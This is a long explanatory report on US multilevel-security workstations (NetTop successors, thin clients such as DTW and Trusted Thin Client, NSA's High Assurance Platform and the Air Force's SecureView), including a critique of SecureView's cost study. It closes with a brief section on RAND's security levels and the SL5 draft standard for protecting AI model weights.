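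These discoveries weakened the case for separation kernels as well as for ordinary hypervisors. A proof about software normally assumes that the hardware works as described, and the Orange Book made a similar assumption. Neumann argues that no operating system can be trustworthy on untrustworthy hardware. A separation kernel can still help by giving each partition its own processor core or clearing more data between time slots, but its designers must know what the partitions share inside the chip.

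Shared processors also provide covert channels. Researchers have sent several tens of bits per second by varying the processor's clock speed. The Defense Department aimed to limit such channels to about one bit per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take about three months to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes, so military designers prefer to keep keys in special hardware. However, the NetTop design with an encryptor for each level kept them in virtual machines on the shared processor.

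Ordinary programming errors remain a threat. On March 4, 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, released fixes for three flaws in its hypervisors and said that attackers appeared to have used them already. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine the flaws to escape it. Two of the three affected VMware Workstation, the product line on which NSA built NetTop.

The 2025 VMware flaws show that capable attackers find and use such flaws before the vendor can fix them, so an agency cannot rely on prompt updates alone. They do not show that NSA's evaluators missed something when they tested VMware for NetTop, because the code had changed a great deal in the two decades since. They also do not show that an attacker could have escaped NetTop's SELinux rules.

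### The cost of sharing hardware

With separate PCs, an attacker who controls the Secret computer has to get through a guard or wait for someone to carry a disc to reach another level. A shared workstation leaves those routes open and adds new ones through the hypervisor, the drivers for shared devices and the processor. If the rest of the setup stays the same, sharing can only weaken the separation. Nobody can reliably estimate how much, because that depends mostly on undiscovered flaws.

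Sharing a hypervisor also links failures more closely. A flaw in Windows may let an attacker into several networks only if the attacker can reach each one, whereas a flaw in the hypervisor can open a path between levels on every workstation that uses it. The agency then has to update or disconnect all those workstations at once, which may cut staff off from every network they use.

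## Thin clients and the High Assurance Platform

NetTop ran a hypervisor on each workstation to keep the levels apart. Thin clients move this separation to a machine room, where one access server connects many users to ordinary servers on each network. NSA's High Assurance Platform (HAP) instead kept the virtual machines on the workstation and used new hardware features to make them more trustworthy. The two efforts overlapped in time and shared contractors, including General Dynamics and Trusted Computer Solutions (TCS).

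### A thin-client session, step by step

TCS developed a product called Trusted Thin Client. Forcepoint, which owned it in 2017, calls the access server a Distribution Console and gives it a separate network card for each security domain. Suppose the analyst wants to read the Secret cable beside the Top Secret intercept:

1. The thin client starts from read-only software and identifies itself to the access server with a digital certificate. The server ignores devices it does not recognize.
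2. The analyst logs in. The access server checks the analyst's password and clearance against a directory and offers only the permitted networks.
3. The analyst opens a Secret desktop. The access server connects, through its Secret network card, to an ordinary Windows server on the Secret network.
4. The analyst's programs run on that Windows server, which sends back pictures of the desktop. The thin client draws them in a window labeled Secret.
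5. When the analyst types in the window, the keystrokes and mouse movements return by the same route.
6. The analyst opens a Top Secret desktop in a second window. It runs on a different server, behind a different network card.

The two documents now appear side by side, but each stays on its own network.

The Windows servers are outside the trusted boundary. If a macro takes over the Secret server, the attacker can read whatever that server can reach on the Secret network, record what users type into their Secret windows and show them false pictures. Reaching Top Secret data is harder. The attacker could send malformed pictures that exploit a flaw in the decoding software, but would then have to defeat the operating system that confines this software to the Secret level.

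Products differ in where the decoding happens. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Ray System Overview* explains that all computing for the Sun Ray, an earlier thin client, takes place on a server. Nearly everything that needs to be trusted is therefore in the machine room. Trusted Thin Client runs the decoding programs for every level on the device itself, so the device is part of the trusted boundary even though it stores nothing.

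A break-in at the access server would do more harm than one at a single NetTop workstation, because the server connects every user's sessions on every network. Forcepoint restricts each administrator's account to one role, so privileged changes require more than one person. If the server also connects to an unclassified network or the internet, the installer leaves out some features, such as support for USB drives at the desk and remote administration of the server.

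### A multilevel operating system in the middle

An access server handles several levels at once, so it needs the multilevel technology that agencies had mostly abandoned on the desktop. The first large deployment used Trusted Solaris, Sun Microsystems' labeled version of its Unix operating system. Sun's *Solaris Trusted Extensions Labeled Security for Absolute Protection* describes a later version, in which the mandatory rules cover files, printing, network connections, windows and devices.

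Users had rejected Trusted Solaris partly because Microsoft programs ran badly on it. This did not matter in a thin-client system, because Windows ran on separate servers and Trusted Solaris only had to keep the connections and windows apart. A few specialists in a machine room now managed the multilevel security, and ordinary users saw little of it beyond the labels on their windows.

### The DoDIIS Trusted Workstation

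The first large deployment began at US Pacific Command. The command ran 13 networks and needed another, but its cable trays were full, as Ryan Durante of the Air Force Research Laboratory recalls in AFCEA's *Desktop System Streamlines Analysis Work*. TCS solved the immediate problem with Sun Ray terminals and a Trusted Solaris server, but it had never installed such a system on a network of more than ten computers. The laboratory helped to scale it up, and the Defense Intelligence Agency then paid to extend it to other commands. The system became the DoDIIS Trusted Workstation (DTW), named after the Department of Defense Intelligence Information Systems, and Durante managed the program.

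Each user had a smart card and could bring up the same session at another terminal in the building by moving the card there. A program called the Trusted Relabeler moved files between levels, so DTW, unlike NetTop, was a transfer solution as well as an access solution. Network Computing's *Reason To Share* reports that the program enforced a Defense Department policy of two reviews before each transfer.

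At first DTW left out unclassified networks. Durante told AFCEA that the reason was policy, not technology, but also that no accredited way to connect them existed yet. The analyst would still have needed a second computer for the press article.

*Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006) reports that 10,000 people were using DTW in May 2006 and that the program planned to add 8,000 by late 2008, for a total of 18,000. The agency's director had ordered DTW for 80 percent of analysts' desktops by the end of fiscal 2007. Network Computing put the number of desktops at 25,000 to 30,000, so the target was between 20,000 and 24,000. If the two counts cover the same desktops, the planned total would still fall short of the target a year after the deadline.

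The Air Force Research Laboratory's *SecureView Overview* (October 2013) still listed DTW among the laboratory's products. By then the laboratory was working on another thin client, SABER, which is unrelated to the coalition cloud service SABRE.

### From NetTop2 to Everfox

TCS also built a Linux thin client, NetTop2, which used technology it had licensed from NSA, with SELinux in place of Trusted Solaris. LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005) describes pilot tests on Wyse terminals. The software did not depend on one company's hardware, which TCS presented as its main advantage over competing systems.

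By 2008 TCS had renamed NetTop2 as SecureOffice Trusted Thin Client. *Linux thin client software certified “Secret”* (Brown, 2008) reports that the US Coast Guard took it through the approval process for Secret and lower networks, so a user could open SIPRNet and NIPRNet from one desk. The Coast Guard had already helped it through the process for Top Secret and lower networks in 2006. Ed Hammersla, a TCS executive, said the later approval was more rigorous because connecting to unclassified networks carries more risk. NSA's evaluators had the same concern about NetTop.

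Published deployment figures are scarce and come mostly from the vendor. A Forcepoint case study, which IoT ONE reposted as *Air Force Central Command (AFCENT) Case Study*, reports 1,648 seats at the command that runs US air operations in the Middle East. The system first connected four classified networks and later six. Forcepoint's *Center for Army Analysis (CAA)* describes an office where one thin client replaced four computers on each desk. Analysts there moved data between the four networks through a separate product, Trusted Gateway System.

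The product has changed owners several times. Raytheon bought TCS in November 2010 (Raytheon, 2010), and the business later became part of Forcepoint. The investment firm TPG then bought Forcepoint's government business from another investor, Francisco Partners, according to Dallas Innovates' *TPG Acquires Forcepoint Cybersecurity Business from Francisco Partners*. The resulting company is called Everfox.

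Everfox still develops the product and has released a version that it says meets Raise the Bar, the government's stricter requirements for cross-domain solutions (Everfox, 2024). Everfox's *Access multiple classified networks* says the product can serve more than 100,000 users on over 60 networks, though this is a claimed capacity rather than a count of users. In August 2026 the company announced a partnership with Kasm Technologies to offer agencies cross-domain workspaces (Bennet, 2026, *Kasm, Everfox to Provide Agencies Cross Domain Access*).

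### What NSA wanted from HAP

NSA awarded General Dynamics the first HAP contract in 2006, and VMware (2007) announced its part in August 2007. In Washington Technology's *Secret sharers gain security, time* (2008), Donald Simard, a co-designer of NetTop, said HAP "essentially became NetTop on a modern platform." General Dynamics' first contract was worth $17.3 million, and IBM received $9.4 million to help with the second release. NSA did not disclose the total cost.

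HAP had broader aims than NetTop. Its goals, according to Dobry's *High Assurance Platform (HAP) High Assurance Challenges* (2009), included a single workstation for everything from unclassified to Top Secret, with secure movement of data between the levels. NSA also wanted to produce approved reference designs that companies could modify and sell. It planned to use commercial parts wherever possible and to deliver the system in stages. Route Fifty's *NSA to offer a secure platform* (2008) reports that Hammersla expected the most important features only in a fourth release, due in 2012.

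### Measuring the software at startup

NetTop's designers had listed the software that starts a PC as a weak point. If an attacker altered the hypervisor on the disk, the workstation would load the altered copy without the user noticing. HAP addressed this with a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

Before a piece of startup software runs, the computer calculates a hash of it, a short value that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The TPM combines each new hash *m* with the value *R* that it already holds:

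*R*(new) = H(*R*(old), *m*)

Here H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece of software that ran and on the order in which the pieces ran. A malicious program can add more hashes to the chain, but it has no practical way to find one that brings *R* back to the value for the approved software.

The TPM can then sign *R* with a key it does not release. A server on the network checks the signature, compares *R* with the expected value and admits or refuses the workstation. NSA's *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World* calls this remote attestation. According to Dobry, the first release used only passive network checks, and the second was to restrict access.

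Measurement identifies the software but cannot show that it has no flaws. A genuine copy of VMware with an undiscovered error produces the expected value, and an attacker can exploit the error after startup without changing that value. Dobry's plans for the second release therefore included measurements while the machine was running. That release also added the hardware limits on devices' memory access that Karger had recommended.

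### Trusted Virtual Environment

General Dynamics turned the first release into a product called Trusted Virtual Environment (TVE), which ran VMware on a Dell desktop. In July 2008, the company said that Dell was taking orders for delivery that year. More than a year later, Dobry reported that the workstation was on sale but that NSA was still waiting for formal authorization to use it on Top Secret networks.

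TVE did not meet all of NSA's goals. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development*, the first release could run only three virtual machines at once, needed a separate cable for each domain, and had no easy way to share data between domains. The second release supported more virtual machines and used encryption to put several networks on one cable, as the NetTop prototype had done in 2000.

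General Dynamics' *TVE Trusted Multilevel Computing Solution* lists two permitted ranges: unclassified through Secret, and Secret through Top Secret. It also says TVE is only for trusted users in low-risk environments. Officials had put much the same limits on NetTop, so hardware-measured startup did not lead them to allow all three levels on one desk.

### How the program ended

By February 2011 NSA was ending new development and had canceled the third release, which would have let users open unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data simultaneously. NSA officials gave two explanations. They told Dark Reading that the commercial market had begun to offer similar capabilities in integrated packages. Cooper reports in *Virtualization* that they also said the security requirements for combining all three levels were not mature enough for a reference design.

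The second explanation better accounts for the loss of the most ambitious feature. Companies could sell hypervisors and measured startup, but officials still had to decide what evidence to require before connecting Top Secret data and the unclassified network to the same machine. Neil Kittleson, who managed NSA's trusted computing work, told Dark Reading that it had been hard to be confident that no data leaked between virtual machines.

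TVE also took too long to accredit. General Dynamics and the government spent 18 months getting it approved, by which time its commercial components were a generation old. Early machines took as long as 40 minutes to start, although General Dynamics and NSA later reduced the startup time to nearly normal.

Some of the work was in use in 2011. A military program called Socrates was using HAP workstations to reduce its number of PCs, the Defense Department had several pilots under way, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was applying some of NSA's methods to its own virtualization projects.

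### Thin clients compared with local virtual machines

Demanding graphics are the main reason to run software on the user's workstation rather than on a server. A 1,600 by 1,200 pixel display with 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second needs about 1.4 gigabits per second before compression. Thin-client software can reduce this greatly by sending only the parts of the screen that change, which works well for email. But a rotating 3D map or a surveillance video changes most of the screen continuously. A local virtual machine avoids sending these screen images over the network, though it still needs safe access to the graphics card.

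Even Durante, who managed DTW, came to support a local machine for such work. In Boland's *One Box, Many Networks Close to Fielding*, Durante praises the simplicity of a Dell computer with the INTEGRITY separation kernel and says that people don't use thin clients partly because they are complex.

A thin client also stops working when it loses its connection to the access server. Forcepoint recommends running several access servers so users can switch to another if one fails, but this does not help if the building's connection is down. While DTW was expanding, the Defense Intelligence Agency was moving servers from about 900 sites into five regional data centers, which made analysts more dependent on long-distance lines. A HAP workstation could keep running programs and opening local files without a connection. HAP's second release supported laptops, which suited units in the field.

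Patching is easier with thin clients because administrators update the desktops on the servers and the devices need little attention. "No one will ever, ever, come to your desk again," Durante promised AFCEA. Each network still needs its own servers, though. An agency with 1,000 HAP workstations and two levels on each would have to update 2,000 copies of Windows and 1,000 host systems. The first HAP release added to this work because staff had to set up and manage each machine locally. Updates to the measured software also change its hash, so someone must add the new value to the approved list or the server may reject healthy machines.

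A stolen Sun Ray contains no classified data, so the agency has, in Durante's words, "lost nothing other than the hardware". A HAP workstation, however, stores its virtual machines on a local disk. HAP's second release encrypted the stored data, so a thief would also need the key, and an agency could dispose of a disk by destroying that key.

Agencies can combine the two approaches by running a thin-client program inside a small local virtual machine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's SecureView workstation supports both, so an analyst can run a mapping program locally and open an email desktop on a server.

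## SecureView and the Air Force cost comparison

SecureView divides one PC into several virtual machines, each on a different network, as NetTop and HAP did. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Citrix and Intel. Agencies have used it since 2011, and a contract signed in 2025 could extend the work to 2035. The laboratory also published the most detailed public comparison of what different workstation designs cost.

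### The request from the intelligence director's office

The project began with a request from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Many analysts had more than the usual three computers. John Woodruff, who managed the laboratory's cross-domain work, says in Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* that it was not unusual to find six to eight on one desk.

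According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ODNI required a workstation that let no data leak, ran demanding programs well, and caused little disruption at the agency that installed it. Staff had to be able to set one up within four hours, and ODNI wanted delivery in less than ten months.

The laboratory spent six months comparing more than a dozen existing solutions. It already ran DTW, a large thin-client system, but chose local virtual machines on Xen, the open-source hypervisor. Its partnership with Citrix and Intel began in early 2010. NSA's HAP office gave advice, other NSA staff tested the product, and Dell and Hewlett-Packard gave the laboratory access to their PCs' firmware.

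### Dividing up the control software

Citrix already sold XenClient, a version of Xen for desktops and laptops. XenClient ran directly on the hardware, whereas NetTop ran VMware on top of Linux. This design removed the host operating system but kept Xen's privileged virtual machine, called the control domain. An attacker who compromised the control domain could probably reach every level.

The laboratory and Citrix therefore built a hardened version, XenClient XT. It moves some of the control domain's work into service VMs, small virtual machines that each do one job for the rest of the system. One operates the network card, another provides the user interface, a third communicates with the server that manages the workstations, and others encrypt traffic.

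Suppose an attacker sends a malformed message that exploits a flaw in the networking software. If that software runs in the control domain, the attacker may gain control of the whole machine. XenClient XT runs it in a separate network service VM, so the attacker gains control of only that VM. If the networks use encryption, that VM handles only encrypted traffic. To reach the analyst's Secret desktop, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the hypervisor or in one of the narrow connections between VMs.

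SELinux rules limit what the control domain and the service VMs may do, and a similar set of rules, Xen Security Modules, applies to the hypervisor. The processor restricts each device to the memory assigned to it, as Karger had recommended. The laboratory assumed that attackers would break into the users' virtual machines and tried to limit what they could reach from there. NetTop's designers had made the same assumption about Windows.

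This design shrinks the control domain but does not eliminate it. SecureView also depends on Xen and the processor, so flaws in either could defeat the separation.

### Locking the disk to the approved software

SecureView measures its software at startup with a TPM, the security chip that HAP also used:

1. During installation, the computer measures the core software and stores the results in the TPM.
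2. At every later start, an Intel processor feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the same software again.
3. If the measurements match, the TPM releases the keys to the encrypted configuration and service VMs.
4. Only then can the user's virtual machines start.

Unlike HAP's remote attestation, this check works without a network connection. If a thief replaces the hypervisor on a stolen laptop, the measurements no longer match and the laptop cannot decrypt its disk. At first, the laboratory made encrypting the users' virtual machines optional, and later versions added support for drives that encrypt all their data.

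As with HAP, an official update changes the measurements, so each upgrade has to lock the keys to new values.

The PC's firmware was also a problem because some of it keeps running after startup in a special processor mode that the hypervisor normally cannot control. In this mode, it can read the memory of every virtual machine. The laboratory worked with Intel on a specification for software that would confine this code.

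### Several networks on one cable

A SecureView workstation can have a separate cable for each network, or one cable that carries them all. With one cable, each network has its own encrypted tunnel, known as a virtual private network (VPN). A service VM at one end of the tunnel encrypts and decrypts the traffic for the analyst's desktop on that network. A commercial device called a VPN concentrator does the same at the other end. This arrangement closely resembles NetTop's use of separate encryptors.

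Assured Information Security, a contractor in Rome, New York, wrote the VPN service VM. The laboratory had brought the company in to advise on hypervisors, and this was the first code it contributed. The company later became the prime contractor for SecureView.

How much encryption the tunnel needs depends on the network that carries it. SIPRNet traffic can cross JWICS in a single tunnel because JWICS is more highly classified. JWICS traffic crossing SIPRNet or the internet needs two tunnels, one inside the other, so that an attacker who breaks one layer of encryption still has to break the second. NSA sets the rules for this in its Commercial Solutions for Classified program, which lets agencies protect classified data with two layers of commercial encryption instead of special government devices.

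Tunnels are useful where a building has only one network and its occupants' work changes. David DeProspero, SecureView's chief engineer, says in AFCEA's *Secure View Presents What Is Needed* that the laboratory often encounters this situation. With tunnels, an agency can add networks without running more cables to the desks, but a fault in the existing cable cuts the user off from every network at once.

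Tunnels also let people work outside secure buildings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the laboratory developed a way to use classified networks remotely, and AFCEA's *A TITAN Set of Solutions* reports that this became SecureView's most popular use. With remote use, someone nearby may read the screen, which no hypervisor can prevent. The laboratory has tried replacing the monitor with augmented-reality glasses. An early test with a fully enclosed headset made DeProspero motion sick.

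### What the analyst can see and move

SecureView's MultiView feature shows windows from different virtual machines side by side, so the analyst can have the press article, the embassy cable and the intercept open on one screen. The reporter from Route Fifty tried it on a laptop in 2013, with a movie and a 3D presentation playing on two networks while a user typed in a simulated Top Secret document.

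The reporter also tried to copy data from one network to another but could not. SecureView is only an access solution. The laboratory offers a separate transfer product, XARBITOR, which inspects and cleans files as they pass between domains.

In 2013 the laboratory described a partial exception, an optional email program from another company that listed messages from several networks in one inbox. Each message stayed on its own network, and only information about it crossed over. Even that information needs care, since the subject line of a Top Secret message may itself be secret.

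SecureView also partly addressed the problem of fake windows, which NetTop's designers had left unsolved. Version 2.0 put colored borders around windows to show their level, and it could change the color of the keys on some keyboards when the user switched virtual machines. A malicious program that imitates another level's desktop should not be able to change the keyboard to match, as long as its virtual machine cannot control the keyboard lights.

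### Approval and growth

SecureView received its first authorization in August 2011, about a year and a half after the laboratory began working with Citrix and Intel. In April 2013 the Defense Intelligence Agency authorized version 1.2 for Top Secret and lower networks. Two days later, SecureView joined the baseline, the government's list of approved cross-domain solutions. Testing for Secret and lower networks, the category that includes a workstation connected to both SIPRNet and NIPRNet, did not start until that September.

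By 2019 SecureView had approvals in both categories, according to Assured Information Security's *SecureView* (2019). For workstations that connect through a single unclassified cable, the company described two combinations, unclassified with Secret and Secret with Top Secret. General Dynamics had listed the same two ranges for TVE. DeProspero says SecureView can technically support any level, but a site's accrediting officials still determine what it may connect.

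Adoption was slow at first. In October 2015, Assured Information Security (2015) reported fewer than 2,500 users and expected more than 10,000 by the end of 2016. Wetsig (2022), in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government*, reports more than 16,000 users in August 2022, twice as many as in 2017. That implies about 8,000 users in 2017, so the company's forecast was too optimistic.

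Some sites had more than 30 domains on one workstation. Woodruff told Route Fifty that his team typically assigned two to three gigabytes of memory to each network, so 30 full desktops running at once would need 60 to 90 gigabytes. A small thin-client VM needs less memory because it only displays a desktop that runs on a server. It keeps no data, and several such VMs can share one read-only copy of their software.

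In 2022 the laboratory planned to add another 4,000 users by 2023. Assured Information Security's *SecureView*, a blog post about the 2025 contract, gives a total of more than 18,000 workstations at over 85 sites. Growth seems to have slowed, although users and workstations are not quite equivalent. The company also reported more than 85 sites in 2019, so either most new users joined at existing sites or the company did not update the count.

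Washington Technology's *Assured Information Security wins $300M Air Force recompete* (2025) describes SecureView as the government's current standard, set by ODNI, for access to several security levels. SecureView is nonetheless a specialized product, with far fewer users than the 231,000 DISA plans to move to DoDNet.

### The loss of Citrix

The laboratory chose commercial software partly to avoid depending on one supplier. In its 2013 presentation, it promised that SecureView would avoid "lock-in" to particular contractors and hardware makers. Citrix then stopped developing XenClient XT soon after the release of SecureView 2.0, which left the team "scrambling for a solution", as Mike Turicchi of the computer maker NCS Technologies recalls. *New Features Coming Soon to SecureView 3.0* (Turicchi, 2017) describes how the project continued.

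Citrix had released the code as open source in June 2014 under the name OpenXT. Assured Information Security completed its purchase of the XenClient XT product line in March 2015. That July it delivered SecureView 2.1, which replaced Citrix's product with OpenXT. The company said it had more than 15 people working full time on OpenXT, more than any other contributor.

The change forced the team to rebuild some features from scratch, and MultiView disappeared while the team worked on more important parts. It returned as Mosaic in version 3.0, which was announced in August 2017. That seems to be the latest version with a public number, although the laboratory has continued to release new ones.

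Open code allowed the product to continue after its supplier left, but somebody still had to maintain it. Assured Information Security's *Open Source Projects* says that the company now maintains OpenXT, so the laboratory depends on a contractor instead of Citrix. This position is somewhat better because another firm could legally take over the open-source code, although in practice few firms have the necessary experience. Assured Information Security was the only bidder for the 2019 SecureView contract, and in 2025 it won again against two other bidders.

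Because SecureView uses Xen, attackers can also study much of the same code as the defenders. When the Xen project finds a serious flaw, it warns a list of organizations before telling the public. Assured Information Security applied to join that list in 2015 because any delay would leave classified systems exposed to a published flaw.

### Raise the Bar

Since 2018 SecureView has also had to meet NSA requirements known as Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes Raise the Bar as a strategy for improving the design, testing and use of every cross-domain solution that protects classified US information. The security company Eclypsium dates its first release to 2018.

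NSA updates the requirements every year to reflect new threats and any weaknesses it has found. According to Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a product must be on the baseline before the Defense Department will deploy it. Adam adds that a government-approved laboratory must test changes, and that the site must install patches, monitor the device and renew its accreditation every year. If a product is no longer on the baseline, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) requires the agency to replace it within an agreed period.

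DeProspero told AFCEA that when new requirements appear, "we have to develop and release a new version of SecureView." The team therefore divides its time between changes NSA requires and changes users want.

An Orange Book rating applied to a fixed version of a product, whereas Raise the Bar treats approval as temporary. Temporary approval suits a PC product better because the hardware and the attacks keep changing, but it requires a permanent staff of developers and testers. Adam estimates that a completely new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so the rules also favor products that are already approved.

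Assured Information Security said in 2019 that SecureView complied with Raise the Bar. The company also calls it one of only two products of its kind that NSA has certified. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because NSA distributes the detailed requirements on restricted government websites.

### The cost study

Ryan Durante, who had managed DTW, and Woodruff compared the cost of four workstation setups in a white paper published around January 2013. FedScoop's *Government/Industry Collaboration Delivers Improved Levels of Security, Performance, and Cost Savings* repeats their claim that SecureView saves the government tens of millions of dollars for every 10,000 users. Connected Social Media's *SecureView* (2013) gives the main figures, with SecureView costing up to 67 percent less than "single-domain architectures" and 45 percent less than thin clients.

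The comparison assumes 10,000 users with three networks each. It covers equipment, power, deployment and management over a full upgrade cycle, plus the time users lose waiting for slow thin clients. The first four rows of the table use the paper's annual costs per user. The last row excludes the lost time.

| Setup | Annual cost per user | Saving with SecureView | Saving for 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
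| Three PCs | $2,489 | 64% | $15.9 million a year |
| One PC and two thin clients | $2,745 | 67% | $18.4 million a year |
| One thin client for all three networks | $1,647 | 45% | $7.5 million a year |
| SecureView | $901 | – | – |
| One thin client, without lost time | About $1,100 | 18% | About $2 million a year |

The 67 percent saving is relative to a mixed setup of one PC and two thin clients, the most expensive of the four. A reader would probably take "single-domain architectures" to mean three separate PCs, and the saving against those is 64 percent. The difference is small, and "up to" makes the headline literally true, but 64 percent is the relevant figure for most agencies that still use a PC for each network.

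The 45 percent is much less secure. Without the charge for lost time, SecureView costs only 18 percent less than a single thin client. Since $901 is 18 percent below about $1,100, the charge must account for roughly $550 of the thin client's $1,647. Durante and Woodruff valued an employee's time at $41 an hour, so they assumed that each user loses

$550 ÷ $41 ≈ 13 hours

a year. With 250 working days, that is about three minutes a day.

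Three minutes is a believable delay for someone who rotates 3D maps over a busy network, but too high an estimate for someone who mainly reads email over a fast connection. An agency could measure its users' delays before choosing between the two designs, since the choice depends heavily on them. Each hour a thin-client user spends waiting adds $41 to that user's annual cost. If SecureView's users lost five more hours a year than the paper allows for, perhaps because they had to restart a slow virtual machine, its remaining $200 advantage would disappear.

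Durante and Woodruff counted no lost time for users of three PCs, though these users have to log in three times, move between keyboards or operate a switch, and search for documents on the right machine. If this also took 13 hours a year, three PCs would cost about $3,000 per user and SecureView would save 70 percent. The omission makes SecureView look slightly worse against separate PCs, and it makes thin clients look worse than they should because the comparison does count the time their users lose.

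Without any lost time, a thin client costs about $1,390 less per year than three PCs, and SecureView costs $1,588 less. The thin client therefore provides about seven-eighths of SecureView's saving. The study gives much stronger support for replacing several computers with one device than for choosing SecureView as that device.

### Where the savings come from

The laboratory's 2013 price list allows a rough check of the estimated savings. A suitable desktop cost $795 before options, and a Citrix license cost $249 through the laboratory's agreement. Three desktops would therefore cost $2,385, and one desktop with a license $1,044. The single desktop would save $1,341, or about $335 a year if the machines last four years. This is about a fifth of the $1,588 that SecureView was supposed to save. The saving would be smaller once the agency paid for the extra memory that several virtual machines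 need.

Electricity accounts for some of the rest. Assured Information Security's 2019 brochure compares three PCs that use over 1,300 watts with one SecureView PC that uses 450. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 2,000 working hours a year, using 850 fewer watts would save $170 a year. But more than 400 watts per PC seems high for ordinary office work. The figures may be the most the power supplies can deliver, in which case the saving would be smaller.

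Most of the claimed saving must therefore come from deployment, management and other equipment. One physical machine is easier to install and repair than three. SecureView's management server can also send new virtual machines and updates to many workstations at once, a capability early HAP machines lacked. However, a workstation with three full Windows desktops still has three copies of Windows to patch, plus SecureView itself. An agency would save less if its administrators spend most of their time on Windows rather than on replacing hardware.

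The study's sponsors also had an interest in its result. Intel made the processors and startup technology that SecureView required, and it supplied an analyst for the study. The laboratory's slide on the comparison is labeled "Summary by Intel". Durante and Woodruff worked for the organization promoting SecureView. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and the study disclosed the charge for lost time. But nobody seems to have published an independent comparison or checked the forecast against actual spending after agencies installed the system.

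### What the government has spent since

Contract records give some idea of the cost of keeping SecureView going. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, shows in *FA875019D0001* that the laboratory committed $99.9 million under the 2019 contract. The laboratory could place orders for five years, and work could continue until April 2026.

The money comes to about $1,250 per user a year if it paid for five years of work for 16,000 users, or about $790 per workstation a year if it paid for seven years and 18,000 workstations. Neither figure can be added directly to the study's $901, because the contract covered research and new versions as well as installation and support, which the study already counts. But both are far more than the $25 per seat that the laboratory advertised in 2013 as its lowest price for maintaining the software.

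The gap partly reflects how the government pays for software it owns. A commercial thin-client vendor has to recover its development costs through its license prices, so those costs appear in a comparison like Durante and Woodruff's. The laboratory pays for SecureView's development through a separate contract, so an agency that installs the workstation may never see the full cost. The 2013 study also could not include the cost of meeting Raise the Bar, which did not yet exist.

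The 2025 contract, EVEREST, is larger. HigherGov's *FA875025DB001* lists a ceiling of $300 million and work that could continue until January 2035. Spending the full amount over ten years on the current 18,000 workstations would cost about $1,670 per workstation per year. This is an upper limit for that number of workstations, not a forecast, because the laboratory may spend less or add many more users. HigherGov's *FA875025DB001-FA875025FB017* lists one order from July 2025, worth up to $95.2 million, for deploying and maintaining the technology.

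### One desk, but still several networks

The white paper includes diagrams of the four setups. The desk has three PCs in the first, a mixture of equipment in the second, one thin client in the third, and one SecureView PC in the fourth. In all four, every domain has its own servers and storage. The laboratory's 2013 presentation includes the SecureView diagram, in which a single encrypted cable runs from the workstation to VPN concentrators and then divides into three domains, each with separate storage and network services.

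Remote access requires the same equipment. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *SecureView* (2022) describes a version for reading SIPRNet from home. This version needs the workstation, the encrypted tunnels, and servers in a SIPRNet data center to provide the user's desktop, programs and storage.

SecureView therefore removes duplicate desktop computers, and with tunnels it can also remove duplicate cables inside a building. The agency still pays for everything else that separate networks duplicate, including copies of the data.

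This also means that the more an agency spends on things the study does not count, the smaller the percentage SecureView saves on its whole budget. Suppose, for illustration, that running the three networks costs another $2,000 per user a year that the study leaves out. Three PCs and their networks would then cost $4,489, and SecureView would still save $1,588, but the saving would be 35 percent instead of 64.

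Cheaper access may encourage agencies to keep more networks. The laboratory advertises that administrators can send out new virtual machines to support new domains or groups of users. A user who already has 30 domains would see only one more icon, but someone would still have to run the network behind it.

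## Isolated networks for model weights: the SL5 standard and RAND's inference data center

NetTop, thin clients and SecureView all gave people easier access to networks that already existed. AI developers first have to decide whether to build a separate network. Above all, they want to keep a model's weights secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

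*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why someone would steal a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and can generate text for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Weights are also easier to isolate than a developer's other secrets, because most work requires only a program that uses them and few engineers need to read them directly. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could leave and take that knowledge with them.

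### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Main protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs and basic encryption |
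| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage only on servers, with strong encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, which people can use only through approved interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate servers with hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

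The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore based on informed judgment rather than test results.

RAND included isolation in SL5 because it doubted that standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also called for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, and for eight independent layers of defense, each strong enough to hold if all the others failed. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach this level and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

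An air gap alone would not be enough. RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, and in 2008 a removable drive carried the agent.btz malware into a classified network.

### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has turned RAND's top security level into a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 in March as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition in June but kept the version number. Contributors included Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

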